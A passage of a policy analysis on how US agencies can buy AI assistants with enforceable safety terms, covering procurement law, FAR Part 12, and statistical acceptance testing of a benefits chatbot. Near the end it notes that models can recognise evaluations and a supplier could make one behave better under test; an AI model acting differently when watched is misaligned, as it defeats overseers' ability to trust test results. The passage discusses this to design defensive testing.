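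In 2025 the Defense Department used other transactions for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. This meant it negotiated with the companies that control the models, and no FAR clause set the terms. That freedom can help an agency obtain testing rights, but it also allows a supplier to restrict how the agency uses the product. Much depends on the negotiators, and *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the acquisition workforce just as the strategy requires it to exercise more discretion.

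Competitors can rarely get the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine an other transaction agreement. GAO reviews procurement contracts and does not consider an other transaction to be one, so it generally checks only whether the agency had the authority to use an other transaction, not whether the agency judged the competitors fairly.

GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018) illustrates that question with the US Transportation Command's plan to move its software to the cloud. In May 2017 the Army, acting for the command, gave REAN Cloud a $2.4 million prototype agreement to move up to six applications. Nextgov's *Oracle wins bid to block TRANSCOM cloud award* (2018) describes REAN as an Amazon cloud reseller. The Army later expanded the work and raised the agreement's value to $9 million. In February 2018, without a new competition, it gave REAN a follow-on production agreement worth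 up to $950 million.

Oracle protested, although it had not competed for the prototype. GAO let the protest proceed because the original announcement had not reasonably described what the Army later bought. It rejected Oracle's argument that the first project was not a real prototype. But the statute allowed a production agreement without competition only if the prototype agreement provided for one, and REAN's did not mention one. The statute also required REAN to have successfully completed the prototype project, and part of the expanded work was unfinished. GAO recommended that the Army terminate the production agreement.

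The completion requirement can be used to protect a safety term, even though GAO did not consider whether REAN's product was good or whether the Army had negotiated adequate terms. If a prototype agreement defines success as passing a specified safety test, an agency that moves to production before the system passes may be exceeding its statutory authority, and GAO will review that. The argument would be harder to win if the agency declared the test passed; in Oracle's case, the Army admitted that the work was incomplete.

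### Other transactions in the Court of Federal Claims

The Court of Federal Claims can hear protests "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement", and its judges disagree about whether that phrase covers other transactions. In 2019 the court ruled that it could not hear SpaceX's protest against Air Force funding for rival launch vehicles, because the Air Force was helping to develop a commercial market and planned to buy launches later in a separate, open competition. The court transferred the case to a federal district court in California, which rejected SpaceX's claims.

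GAO dismissed MD Helicopters' protest over Army helicopter prototypes, and a district court in Arizona then ruled that only the Court of Federal Claims could hear the case. The company never refiled there. The Court of Federal Claims later accepted protests over prototype helicopter equipment in 2022 and the production of military vehicles in 2024.

In the Raytheon case, Judge Bonilla tried to draw these decisions together. The Missile Defense Agency had dropped Raytheon from a program to develop an interceptor for hypersonic missiles, and Raytheon said the agency had used criteria it never announced. Bonilla called the court the "de facto forum" for protests over defense other transactions and ruled that it can hear them when the agreement is intended to give the government a direct benefit in products or services. An agreement to develop an AI system for the Defense Department's own use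 would meet that test.

A few months later Judge Hertling took a narrower view in *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States* (2025). The Army was running a seven-step contest to replace five business systems. Telesto alleged that Accenture had faked part of a technology demonstration and that the Army had relaxed the requirements for a later one. Hertling ruled that the court had no power to review how the Army ran the prototype phase. The court could check whether the Army had complied with the statute on other transactions, and he found that it had. He added that Telesto would have lost anyway, because the record showed no errors that had harmed its chances.

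A company that suspects a rival of not passing a safety test would make the same kind of complaint as Telesto, and whether the court hears it may depend on the judge. WilmerHale's *The Telesto Decision* (2025) notes that Hertling's ruling does not bind the court's other judges. In November 2026 another judge accepted jurisdiction over some of these protests, which Morrison Foerster's *Blue Water, Murky Seas* (2026) calls the court's broadest claim yet.

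Weak outside review helps protect a safety term because a company that cannot meet the term has few places to challenge it. But the agency can also waive the term for a favored supplier with little risk of having to explain why.

### The benefits assistant by two routes

If the benefits agency ordered the assistant from a reseller on GSA's Schedule, it could have the product within weeks, but probably with none of its three terms in full. The reseller cannot reduce the model's errors, so it would be unwise to guarantee an error rate below 1%. The agency could still test the assistant with its own questions, as any user could, unless the license forbids this. It would have no right to see logs or get the developer's help with an evaluation. M-25-22 directs the agency to obtain regular monitoring rights, but a reseller cannot grant access it does not have. The agency would learn of model changes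 only if the developer announced them to all its customers.

If the agency runs a negotiated competition and an integrator wins, the integrator can reasonably accept the 1% threshold because it controls much of the assistant. It can restrict answers to approved benefits documents, send difficult questions to staff or switch to a better model. It can also let the agency test the finished assistant. Notice of model changes remains the weakest of the three terms, because the integrator can notify the agency only if the developer notifies the integrator. The agency should therefore require offerors to prove either that the developer has agreed to notify them of changes or that they can keep using a fixed version of the model.

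The negotiated route would take the agency much longer, and competitors could protest both the solicitation and the award. We think the delay is worth accepting for a system that tells people whether they qualify for benefits. If officials cannot wait, they could place a small Schedule order, test the product with staff instead of the public, and use the measured error rate to set the threshold for a negotiated competition.

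## What the commercial-product rules let an agency demand

The benefits agency could bargain in a negotiated competition, but the rules on commercial products would still apply. If companies already sell similar assistants to private customers, a federal statute directs the agency to prefer those existing products to custom-built ones. Part 12 of the FAR also limits the terms of the purchase, broadly to those that the law requires or that private customers customarily get.

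An agency can follow the preference for commercial products and still violate Part 12, for instance by buying a commercial assistant but demanding an audit right that no private customer has. If it pays a contractor to build a new assistant instead, Part 12 does not limit the terms, but the agency must first determine that no commercial product would meet its needs.

### The preference for existing products

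Congress created the preference for commercial products in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. It now appears in 10 U.S.C. § 3453 for defense agencies and 41 U.S.C. § 3307 for civilian ones. A Senate report on the act predicted that buying proven products would reduce the need for research, detailed specifications and "expensive product testing". That prediction depends on earlier customers having already found the faults. This is a weaker assumption for an AI assistant, since one that works well for a retailer may still misstate a benefits rule.

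The Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018) sets out the steps in the defense version of the statute. As far as practicable, an agency must state its needs in terms of functions, performance or essential physical characteristics, and in a way that lets commercial products compete. It must also use its market research to determine whether a commercial product meets its requirements, could meet them if modified, or could meet them if the agency changed the requirements "to a reasonable extent".

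The benefits agency's 1% threshold suits this scheme because it specifies performance and leaves the method to the supplier. If no existing assistant can meet 1%, the agency has to consider whether it could accept 2%. It can refuse to relax the figure, but it should be able to explain how the extra wrong answers would harm claimants.

The assistant would probably count as a commercial product even if no private customer has used it for questions about federal benefits. The definition covers products offered to the public with modifications of a kind customarily available in the market, such as loading an assistant with a customer's own documents. It also covers minor changes made only for the government, as long as they do not significantly alter the product's nongovernmental function. An extra safety filter could qualify as a minor change, but retraining the model from scratch probably would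 not.

Agencies have found it increasingly hard to avoid the preference. Govini, a company that sells commercial software to the Defense Department, listed the main changes in a 2025 Supreme Court brief supporting Percipient.ai's attempt to enforce the preference. A 2015 law prohibits non-commercial information technology purchases above a set dollar amount unless the head of the agency determines in writing that no commercial item is suitable. An executive order of April 2025 requires contracting officers across the government to get approval from a senior procurement executive before buying any non-commercial product or service. Govini's brief also cited a White House estimate that the government could have saved $345 billion over 25 years by buying more off-the-shelf technology, a figure Govini had a commercial interest in stressing.

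### Palantir and the Army's intelligence system

The Army wanted to replace the Distributed Common Ground System-Army, the software it used to process and distribute intelligence from many sensors. The existing version's data architecture was more than ten years old. In July 2014 MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, recommended that the Army buy a commercial cloud service and a commercial data platform, then integrate other applications with them.

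The Army next sent companies three requests for information. The first covered their experience managing software development projects. Palantir, which had been selling a data platform called Gotham since 2009, objected that the second focused on companies' ability to build custom software instead of on what existing software could do. Palantir repeatedly told the Army that it could buy the core of the new system instead of building it. In July 2015 an Army analysis also favored combining commercial software with some custom development, and found that such combinations were already in use and would need only minor development.

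The Army's market research report, dated July 13, 2015, reached the opposite conclusion. It named three features that were supposedly unavailable commercially, including "data fusion", but gave no analysis and did not discuss whether a commercial product could be modified or whether the Army could relax its requirements. The report also faulted Palantir for giving no examples of relevant development experience. In December the Army asked for offers from companies to design, build and integrate the system. The winner would work under a six-year contract, and the Army would initially reimburse its costs.

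GAO denied Palantir's protest in May 2016, and Palantir went to the Court of Federal Claims on June 30. The next day, six months after the solicitation, the government formally determined that no commercial item would meet the need. The court ruled for Palantir and permanently barred the Army from awarding a contract under that solicitation. The Army had to comply with the statute before it could award any contract for the system.

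The Federal Circuit affirmed the injunction in September 2018. It acknowledged that no statute or regulation requires an agency to document its determination about commercial products. But the record must be good enough for a court to review, and the Army had dismissed commercial products in a few conclusory sentences after being told repeatedly that they might work. The court did not find that Gotham met every requirement, and it did not order the Army to buy Gotham.

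By then the Army had changed its approach. In March 2018 it gave Palantir and Raytheon places on a contract worth up to $876 million over ten years, and soldiers tried both companies' products. A year later the Army chose Palantir's. Schooner wrote in *Commercial Products and Services* that the court's decision "appears to inject vitality and urgency" into the market research requirement, which agencies had been able to treat as a formality.

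The Army lost because it had not done the analysis, so an agency with a genuine safety reason for building its own system can avoid the same result by doing that analysis. The benefits agency could test the leading commercial assistants on several hundred real benefits questions. If the best gave harmful answers 4% of the time, the agency could ask the suppliers whether they could reduce the rate, and at what cost. A court could then review those results and a short explanation of why 4% is too high. If the agency only stated that commercial AI is "not safe enough", it would repeat the Army's mistake.

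### Terms that private customers do not get

The 1994 act also requires the FAR to list the clauses for commercial purchases and requires agencies to use only those clauses "to the maximum extent practicable". Before the overhaul, Part 12 also explicitly banned extra terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice, unless the agency approved a waiver.

GAO enforced the ban in *Smelkinson Sysco Food Services* (1999), where a distributor objected to a clause in a military food contract about the pricing of goods it obtained from its own affiliates. GAO upheld the protest because the agency had no waiver and had not established through market research that the clause was customary. In *Verizon Wireless* (2012), GAO upheld a protest against terms that GSA wanted for mobile phone service, again because the agency's market research did not support them.

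The leading court decision concerns Medicare, the federal health insurance program. The agency that runs Medicare hires contractors to find payments it should not have made to hospitals and doctors, and gives each contractor a fee out of the money recovered. Under the 2008 contracts, a contractor could send its invoice once the agency had collected the money, typically 41 days after demanding it. In 2014 the agency proposed to make contractors wait until the hospital's or doctor's appeal had passed the second of five levels, which would usually take 120 to 420 days.

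CGI Federal, one of the contractors, protested instead of making an offer. It argued that private customers usually pay such auditors within 60 days after an overpayment is found, according to Mondaq's *Court of Federal Claims Limits Applicability of Commercial Requirements*. The government did not dispute that the services were commercial or that the new payment terms departed from customary practice. It argued that the agency was placing orders under GSA's Schedule, and that Part 12 governed the Schedule contracts but not the orders. GAO had accepted a similar argument, according to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Reverses CFC's CGI Federal Decision*, and the Court of Federal Claims accepted this one.

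In *CGI Federal Inc. v. United States*, Judge Moore (2015), writing for the Federal Circuit, rejected the view that FAR Part 12 did not cover Schedule orders. The FAR's definitions of "acquisition", "solicitation" and "contract" were broad enough to include a request for quotes and the order that follows. The rules on Schedule orders did not explicitly say that Part 12 applied, but Part 12 applied by its own terms and took precedence over any inconsistent part of the FAR. The payment terms were therefore unlawful.

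The Medicare agency understandably did not want to pay fees on recoveries that providers might overturn on appeal, but Moore did not weigh that reason for the delay. Once both sides agreed that the term was not customary, the only remaining question was whether the rule applied. An agency that adds an unusual safety term to a commercial purchase could lose in the same way, even if the term would prevent many harmful answers. The agency's chance to argue that the term is necessary comes when it seeks permission to use it.

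### How waivers worked before the overhaul

Under the old text, a contracting officer could adjust the standard commercial clause to fit the market, using addenda to the solicitation and contract. According to SamSearch, the officer could not change certain paragraphs, including those on disputes, invoices and payment, because they implement statutes. The officer needed a waiver to add a term that was inconsistent with customary market practice. The waiver request had to describe the customary practice, explain why the term was needed, and include a determination that the customary practice would not meet the government's needs.

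An official above the contracting officer decided whether to grant a waiver. At the State Department, this was the head of the contracting activity, the official in charge of a purchasing organization, according to CustomsMobile's *Tailoring of provisions and clauses for the acquisition of commercial items*. CustomsMobile's copy of the old FAR section shows that a waiver could cover one contract or a class of contracts for the same item. An agency that bought many AI assistants could therefore have justified a testing right once and used it repeatedly.

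A waiver request needs different evidence from the analysis the Army failed to do in Palantir. That analysis looks at what commercial products can do, so that the agency can decide whether to buy one. To justify an unusual term in a waiver request, the agency needs to know what suppliers promise their other customers, which a contracting officer may not learn from product demonstrations.

### What the overhaul changes

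Schwabe's *Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025) compares the old and new text and shows how much the FAR Council removed. The old part described market research as "an essential element" of a purchasing strategy and included instructions for stating agencies' needs. The new part mostly refers readers to Part 10 for market research. Agencies previously had to buy commercial products when these were "available", and must now do so when "the agency determines that they are available". This gives more weight to the agency's judgment, but the statute behind the Palantir decision still applies.

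The changes to contract terms matter more for safety requirements. The rewritten part, which the council publishes online as *FAR Overhaul*, omits the old ban on terms inconsistent with customary practice. It lists the clauses for commercial purchases and bars agencies from including any others without a deviation, unless an agency's own supplement to the FAR directs contracting officers to use them.

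An agency used to need a waiver to add an unusual term. Under the new text, a waiver instead removes or adjusts a government clause that the contracting officer finds inconsistent with customary practice. The head of the contracting activity approves a waiver for one purchase, and the senior procurement executive approves one for a class of purchases. Agencies cannot waive clauses that implement a statute or an executive order. An agency could therefore drop a safety clause from a commercial contract with one official's approval if the clause implements neither, but it may need a deviation to add the same clause.

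OMB's M-25-22 requires AI contracts to let the agency monitor and evaluate the system, but Part 12 lists no clause for this. The agency could put the right in its description of the service and argue that this is not a separate "clause". If it has evidence that private customers get the same right, it could adjust the standard commercial clause, which the new text allows "to reflect customary commercial practice". Otherwise it should obtain a deviation or adopt a clause in its own supplement, as GSA proposes to do for language models.

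Two other passages in the rewritten part favor suppliers. One tells agencies to rely on the supplier to do all the testing needed to ensure that a commercial service meets the contract before the supplier presents it for acceptance. The agency may still test the assistant afterwards, but it is harder to justify demanding to supervise the supplier's own tests. The other passage says that agencies should generally not require technical information about commercial software that the supplier does not customarily give the public. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions. Agencies also need not accept a standard license unless it is consistent with federal law and otherwise meets their needs.

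The rewrite may also reopen the question, decided in CGI's favor, of whether the limits on clauses cover orders under GSA's Schedule. The rewritten rules direct agencies to buy from existing government-wide contracts, including the Schedule, when these offer suitable commercial products, and to use the procedures in subpart 12.2 when they do not. Because the limits are in that subpart, the government could argue that they no longer cover Schedule orders. A supplier could reply that Part 12 still takes precedence over inconsistent parts of the FAR, and that the 1994 act has not changed. No decision described here settles the question.

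For purchases of up to $9 million, the new text calls for a simplified request for quotations, which gives the contracting officer broad discretion over how to evaluate responses. Above that amount, an agency usually combines Part 12 with the procedures for negotiated purchases. A negotiated competition for the benefits assistant would therefore give the agency more time and room to discuss terms, but Part 12 would still limit the clauses it could impose.

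Defense buyers must also follow DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, in effect since February 1, 2026. It requires market research to include, at a minimum, contact with knowledgeable people in government and industry about existing products and prices. If the department has bought a product under the commercial rules before, a contracting officer who wants to use other rules must ask the head of the contracting activity to review the earlier decision. An office that wants stricter safety terms for a chatbot already bought this way therefore cannot relabel it as a military product without requesting that review.

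On September 18, 2026, the FAR Council proposed turning the rewritten Part 12 into a formal regulation and took comments until October 19. Wiley expects the changes to Part 12 and to negotiated purchasing to affect contractors more than anything else in that round (*FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*). The same proposals would move the procedures for Schedule orders from the FAR to GSA's supplement. This move could further weaken CGI's argument about precedence, because the rule that gives Part 12 precedence refers to other parts of the FAR, not to agency supplements.

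### The benefits agency's three terms

Each of the agency's terms has a version that resembles what AI suppliers already offer and a stronger version that few standard contracts contain.

| Term | Close to current commercial practice | Likely to need a deviation or supplement clause |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% harmful answers | A performance requirement that the assistant must meet in a test before acceptance | A continuing guarantee, with refunds or damages if the rate rises |
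| Right to run tests | Questions that agency staff put to the assistant through its normal interface | Access to detailed logs, unpublished test results or the developer's engineers |
| Notice of model changes | A fixed version of the model, with notice before the supplier retires it | Notice before every change, including changes to filters and standing instructions |

AI developers' standard terms commonly disclaim any promise that answers will be accurate, so a guaranteed error rate is not customary. But the agency can make the error rate a product specification instead, just as a buyer of commercial printers can specify 40 pages a minute without asking the manufacturer for an unusual legal promise. It can specify an assistant that gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of a set of test questions, and reject one that fails. This protects the agency less than a guarantee would, because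 passing a test in March is weak evidence of the error rate in November.

Testing is easier because the benefits agency doesn't need to see anything the supplier keeps confidential. If the license allows it, the agency could run 2,000 questions every quarter and count the mistakes. It would need more access to find out why the error rate had risen, and Part 12's limits on technical information would then apply.

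The agency can base its notice term on an existing commercial practice. Many developers let business customers select a dated version of a model and announce in advance when they will withdraw it, because an unexpected change can break a customer's software. A fixed version gives the benefits agency much of what it wants from the notice term. But the supplier may still change the safety filters or the instructions around the model, and either change can alter the model's answers.

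### Is safety testing customary?

Part 12 does not define customary commercial practice, so whether safety testing qualifies depends on whose practice counts. The case that it does is strongest if the comparison is with large customers in regulated industries. In 2011 banking regulators told US banks to validate the models they buy from vendors as well as those they build. A bank or hospital that lets a chatbot answer questions about loans or medication has good reasons to test it first and to keep testing it. The benefits agency is more like these customers than like a small business that accepts a developer's terms by clicking a button. Developers also run safety tests on new models and often publish the results, so a testing requirement would not be a departure from what they already do.

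The case against is that testing can be common without customers having a contractual right to it. A bank may test a chatbot every month although its supplier has promised it nothing. A developer that publishes test results voluntarily can stop, and it may refuse to let a customer choose the tests. The dispute in CGI was also about what a contract allowed, in that case when a contractor could send its invoice. Even if some hospitals have negotiated strong testing rights, those contracts are usually confidential, and a few unusually powerful customers do not establish a custom. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) similarly object that GSA's AI terms depart from common commercial practice.

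We think testing through the normal interface is customary enough for the benefits agency to require, but access to logs and internal results is not yet. The agency could gather better evidence during market research by asking each supplier what testing rights it gives its largest bank and hospital customers, and requesting sample contract language. If three of five suppliers already give such customers access to logs, the contracting officer can cite that when adjusting the standard clause. If none do, the officer can include the suppliers' replies in the request for a deviation and explain why counting wrong answers would not be enough to correct them.

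## Writing a safety requirement that can be tested

The benefits agency can make its 1% limit a product specification and reject an assistant that exceeds it, but only if the specification defines which questions to ask and what counts as harm. "Fewer than 1% harmful answers" is too vague, because the agency and the supplier could ask the same assistant different questions, judge harm differently, and measure 2% and 0.6%. Both would be right, so the agency couldn't justify rejecting the assistant.

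### Turning a goal into a term

A testable term defines what counts as an error, which questions the test will use, how many errors are allowed, who grades the answers, when the test takes place and what happens if the system fails. Defining an error takes the most work. An assistant that gives a claimant an office's old phone number wastes the claimant's time, but a wrong appeal deadline can make the claimant lose the benefit. The agency should probably count the wrong deadline as harmful and the old phone number as a lesser defect.

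The agency also has to stop the supplier from meeting the limit with a useless assistant, such as one that avoids harmful answers by telling everyone to call the office. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) describes a benefits assistant that would have to answer only from approved documents, cite the supporting sections and pass ambiguous eligibility cases to staff, but also resolve a target share of questions without staff help.

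The benefits agency's term might read:

> Within 30 days after delivery, the agency will put 1,693 questions to the assistant. The agency will draw them at random from the questions that claimants asked its staff in the previous 12 months, and will not show them to the contractor before the test. An answer is harmful if it misstates a rule, amount or deadline in a way that could cause a claimant to lose money or benefits. Two agency benefits specialists will grade each answer separately, and a third will decide where they disagree. The assistant passes if it gives no more than 10 harmful answers and resolves at least 80% of the questions without referring the claimant to staff. If it fails, the agency may reject it. The contractor may submit a corrected version once, within 30 days, for a test on new questions.

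The agency should set the limit before anyone sees a result. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that in AI regulation generally, a public authority should fix the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the system must handle before testers measure the system. They take the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. Whether 1% is low enough for the benefits agency depends on how many wrong answers its officials will accept in return for faster service, which a statistician can't decide for them. Liang adds that changing a threshold can matter as much as changing the model, and wants a written justification for it.

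### Outcomes, processes and reasonable efforts

The draft term requires an outcome. To prove a breach, the agency only has to count harmful answers.

Outcome requirements work poorly for rare harms. If one answer in 100,000 reveals another claimant's records, a test of 1,693 questions has less than a 2% chance of exposing the fault. A test that uses ordinary questions also reveals little about how the system responds to deliberate attacks.

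For those risks, the agency can require a process, such as red-teaming before delivery, with a written report. It can prove a breach if the report never arrives or omits something the contract requires, but even a complete report doesn't prove that the assistant is safe. A supplier could hire inexperienced testers, give them one afternoon and truthfully report that they found nothing. The contract should specify who may do the testing, how many hours they must spend and which kinds of attack they must try, and should require the supplier to list the problems it has not fixed.

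Some contracts require only effort. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the clause GSA adopted in the autumn of 2026, which requires suppliers to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a language model to prioritize accuracy. The clause also reserves the government's right to run its own automated assessments. To prove a breach of the effort requirement, an agency would have to find out what the supplier did and then persuade a judge that a reasonable developer would have done more. The supplier holds most of the evidence of what it did. A supplier that had worked hard on its assistant might comply even if the assistant had a 3% error rate.

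The "reasonable efforts" wording is still useful alongside the 1% limit, though it is a poor substitute for it. No developer can guarantee how a language model will respond to every question, so a careful one might refuse a fixed limit but accept "reasonable efforts". The wording also covers problems that nobody thought to test for.

### How many answers to test

Suppose the assistant's true rate of harmful answers is exactly 1%. Each answer then has a 0.99 chance of being harmless, and the chance that *n* answers in a row are all harmless is 0.99ⁿ. The agency wants an assistant this bad to pass no more than 5% of the time, so it needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

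*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so 299 answers must pass without a single failure. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives a well-known shortcut. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. Stricter limits need proportionally larger tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a limit of 0.1% would take about 2,995 cases without an error.

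The 95% means that an assistant at the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that an assistant that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough.

The same test can easily reject a good supplier. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true rate of about 0.017%, roughly one-sixtieth of the contract's limit.

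Manufacturers have long faced this problem when they inspect batches of parts. They distinguish the consumer's risk of accepting a bad batch from the producer's risk of having a good one rejected, and *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains how the choice of both risks determines the size of the test. The usual solution is an "acceptance number", which *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines as the most defective items that an inspector can find and still accept the batch. If the agency tests *n* answers and allows *c* harmful ones, an assistant with true rate *p* passes with probability

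Σ (from *k* = 0 to *c*) C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. Each row below keeps the agency's risk at about 5%.

| Answers tested | Harmful answers allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 47% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 67% |
| 773 | 3 | 5% | 46% | 87% |
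| 1,693 | 10 | 5% | 77% | Over 99% |
| 3,140 | 22 | 5% | 95% | Over 99% |

A contract that allows 10 harmful answers in a larger test protects claimants as well as one that allows none in a smaller test. The larger test mainly protects the supplier, and it costs more. If a specialist needs ten minutes to check an answer against the benefits rules, each grader would spend about 50 hours on the smallest test, 280 on the test in the draft term and more than 520 on the largest. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the limit, and fixes both risks before choosing the test size. The agency could do the same, and let offerors comment on the supplier's risk before it issues the final solicitation.

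The contract must also state who bears the burden of proof. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) assumes that a model's failure rate is at or above the limit unless the measured rate is well below it. A supplier might prefer that its product pass unless the agency proves that the true rate is above 1%. In a test of 299 answers, the agency would need at least seven harmful ones to prove that, so an assistant with a true rate of 2% would pass about 60% of the time.

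Repeated attempts also weaken the test. An assistant at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 14% chance of passing at least once in three tries, even with new questions each time. The draft term therefore allows one retest. Stopping a test as soon as the results look good has a similar effect, unless the testers use a method that corrects for it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers such a method for a related quantity, the probability that the system will fail in a way testers have not yet seen. Testers continue until an upper bound on that probability falls below a threshold set in advance.

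### What a passed test can miss

The calculation assumes that the agency draws its questions independently and at random from those that claimants will ask. Officials who write the questions will probably break this assumption, because they know the rules and write clearly, whereas claimants leave out facts and confuse one program with another. Such differences can change how a model responds. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording or format, with no change in meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5–20%.

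In its February 2026 *New Report*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Claimants care about generalized accuracy, but estimates of it are less certain because they depend on which questions the tester picked. For the same reason, the agency cannot ask 300 questions ten times each and treat the result as 3,000 independent answers. Repeating questions does show whether the assistant gives the same answer every time. Princeton researchers urged NIST to make this kind of reliability a separate evaluation objective, arguing in *NIST benchmark reliability* that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

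An average can also hide a badly served group. If 5% of questions concern disability benefits and the assistant gets 10% of those harmfully wrong, those errors add only half a percentage point to the overall rate. The agency could set a separate limit for such questions, but it would need a separate sample large enough to test whether the assistant meets it.

*Best Practice* (2026), published by NAAIMES, a network of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends keeping test material private, as OMB does. A supplier can benefit from seeing the questions even without cheating. If the agency sends it the full list of wrong answers after a failed test, its engineers will correct those answers first. The draft term therefore requires new questions for the retest. The agency can give the supplier a few examples and a description of the other errors,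 and keep the remaining questions secret.

Grading is harder to protect from disputes. When the contract allows only a few harmful answers, one disputed answer can decide whether the supplier gets paid, and benefits rules are so complicated that even experienced staff can disagree about them. Grading each answer twice helps. So does a trial round before the contract is awarded, in which specialists grade the same sample answers and rewrite the definition of a harmful answer wherever they disagree.

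Having another language model grade the answers could save the agency money, but grading errors could change the test result. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfect assistant would have only a 5% chance of passing the 299-answer test. If the model instead misses 30% of harmful answers, an assistant that answers harmfully 1.4% of the time would appear to meet the limit. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample, and suggests using automated grading for screening alongside periodic human review. The benefits agency could have a model screen all the answers, then have specialists check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.

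A model may also behave differently during a test. Language models can often pick up signs that a question is part of an evaluation, such as unusually tidy wording or hundreds of similar requests in a row. A supplier could exploit this to make its model perform better when tested, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. The best protection is to grade a sample of answers that the assistant has already given to real claimants, with their personal details removed, because there is then no separate test for the supplier or the model to recognize.

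Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* notes that statistical guarantees in general depend on the configuration used for calibration. The agency should record the exact configuration it accepted, including the filters and approved documents, and repeat at least a smaller test after any change it learns of.

### Checking performance after acceptance

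An agency normally sets out its later checks in a quality assurance surveillance plan, which lists the parts of the supplier's work the agency will inspect, how and how often it will inspect them, and who will do it. JD Supra notes that M-25-22 recommends these plans for AI services, along with contract incentives tied to the plan's targets. The plan directs the agency's own staff, so the contract itself must include the supplier's duty to provide live answers for grading and any effect on its payment.

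If the agency grades 2,000 randomly chosen live answers every quarter and the true rate of harmful answers is 1%, it would expect to find 20, but chance alone would often shift the count by several. At 95% confidence, the agency can conclude that the true rate is below 1% if it finds 12 or fewer harmful answers, and above 1% if it finds 29 or more. It can conclude neither from a count of 13 to 28. A contract that penalizes the supplier whenever "the error rate exceeds 1%" therefore leaves room for dispute whenever the count falls in that range.

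The agency can avoid much of this dispute by basing payment on the count of harmful answers instead of the true rate. The supplier might earn its full quarterly fee if the count is 12 or lower. Between 13 and 28, it would lose a small part of the fee and have to explain and correct the errors. At 29 or more, it would lose a larger part, and the agency could demand a return to the previous version. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would earn the full fee in about 79% of quarters, so a sensible supplier would set its price to allow for occasional deductions.

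The supplier also has a financial reason to improve the count in ways the agency doesn't want. For example, the supplier could make the assistant send every difficult question to staff, so the requirement to resolve 80% of questions should continue after acceptance. The supplier should also have no part in choosing which answers the agency grades.

### Who can do the testing

The supplier can test the system most cheaply because it already has the engineers and the access, but it also has the strongest interest in a good result. The agency can reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the questions and grading the answers itself, so that the supplier only runs the system.

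Agency staff know the benefits rules better than anyone else, but few agencies have people who can design a statistical test. NIST guidance could help. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing, running and reporting such tests. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff but also invited comments from procurement specialists, and acknowledges that these evaluations cannot meet every objective. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework (2026) helps evaluators design an assessment for a particular use.

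An independent company could supply the missing skills, and its findings may be more credible in a dispute than those of either party. The agency would still have to provide specialists who know what a correct answer is. It would also need a contract that lets an outsider use the assistant and see its logs. The agency should choose and pay the company itself.

GSA offers help through USAi, its platform for trying several companies' models. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) advertises side-by-side evaluation of tools from different vendors and dashboards that track performance over time. The platform was free when it opened in August 2025, but agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, argued in the article that the service spares agencies months of approvals and lets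 GSA handle the "boring" work of acquisition and testing. USAi could help the benefits agency choose which models to consider. It is less useful for acceptance, because a model's score on the platform is weak evidence of how an integrator's finished assistant will perform with its own documents, filters and instructions.

The other federal source of expertise is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Center signed an agreement with GSA in March 2026 to support evaluation on USAi. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on assessments before deployment and for tools that agencies can use to measure performance afterwards. The Center will also choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk's *GSA,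 NIST launch AI evaluation standards partnership*. Neither announcement gives test results.

In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, published DualChem under a separate partnership with the Center. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes. Scale reported results for about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions accurately; the best reached about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale did not make the questions public. DualChem came out 20 months after the partners announced their agreement in February 2025, which suggests that an agency cannot expect the Center to produce a new test in time for a single purchase.

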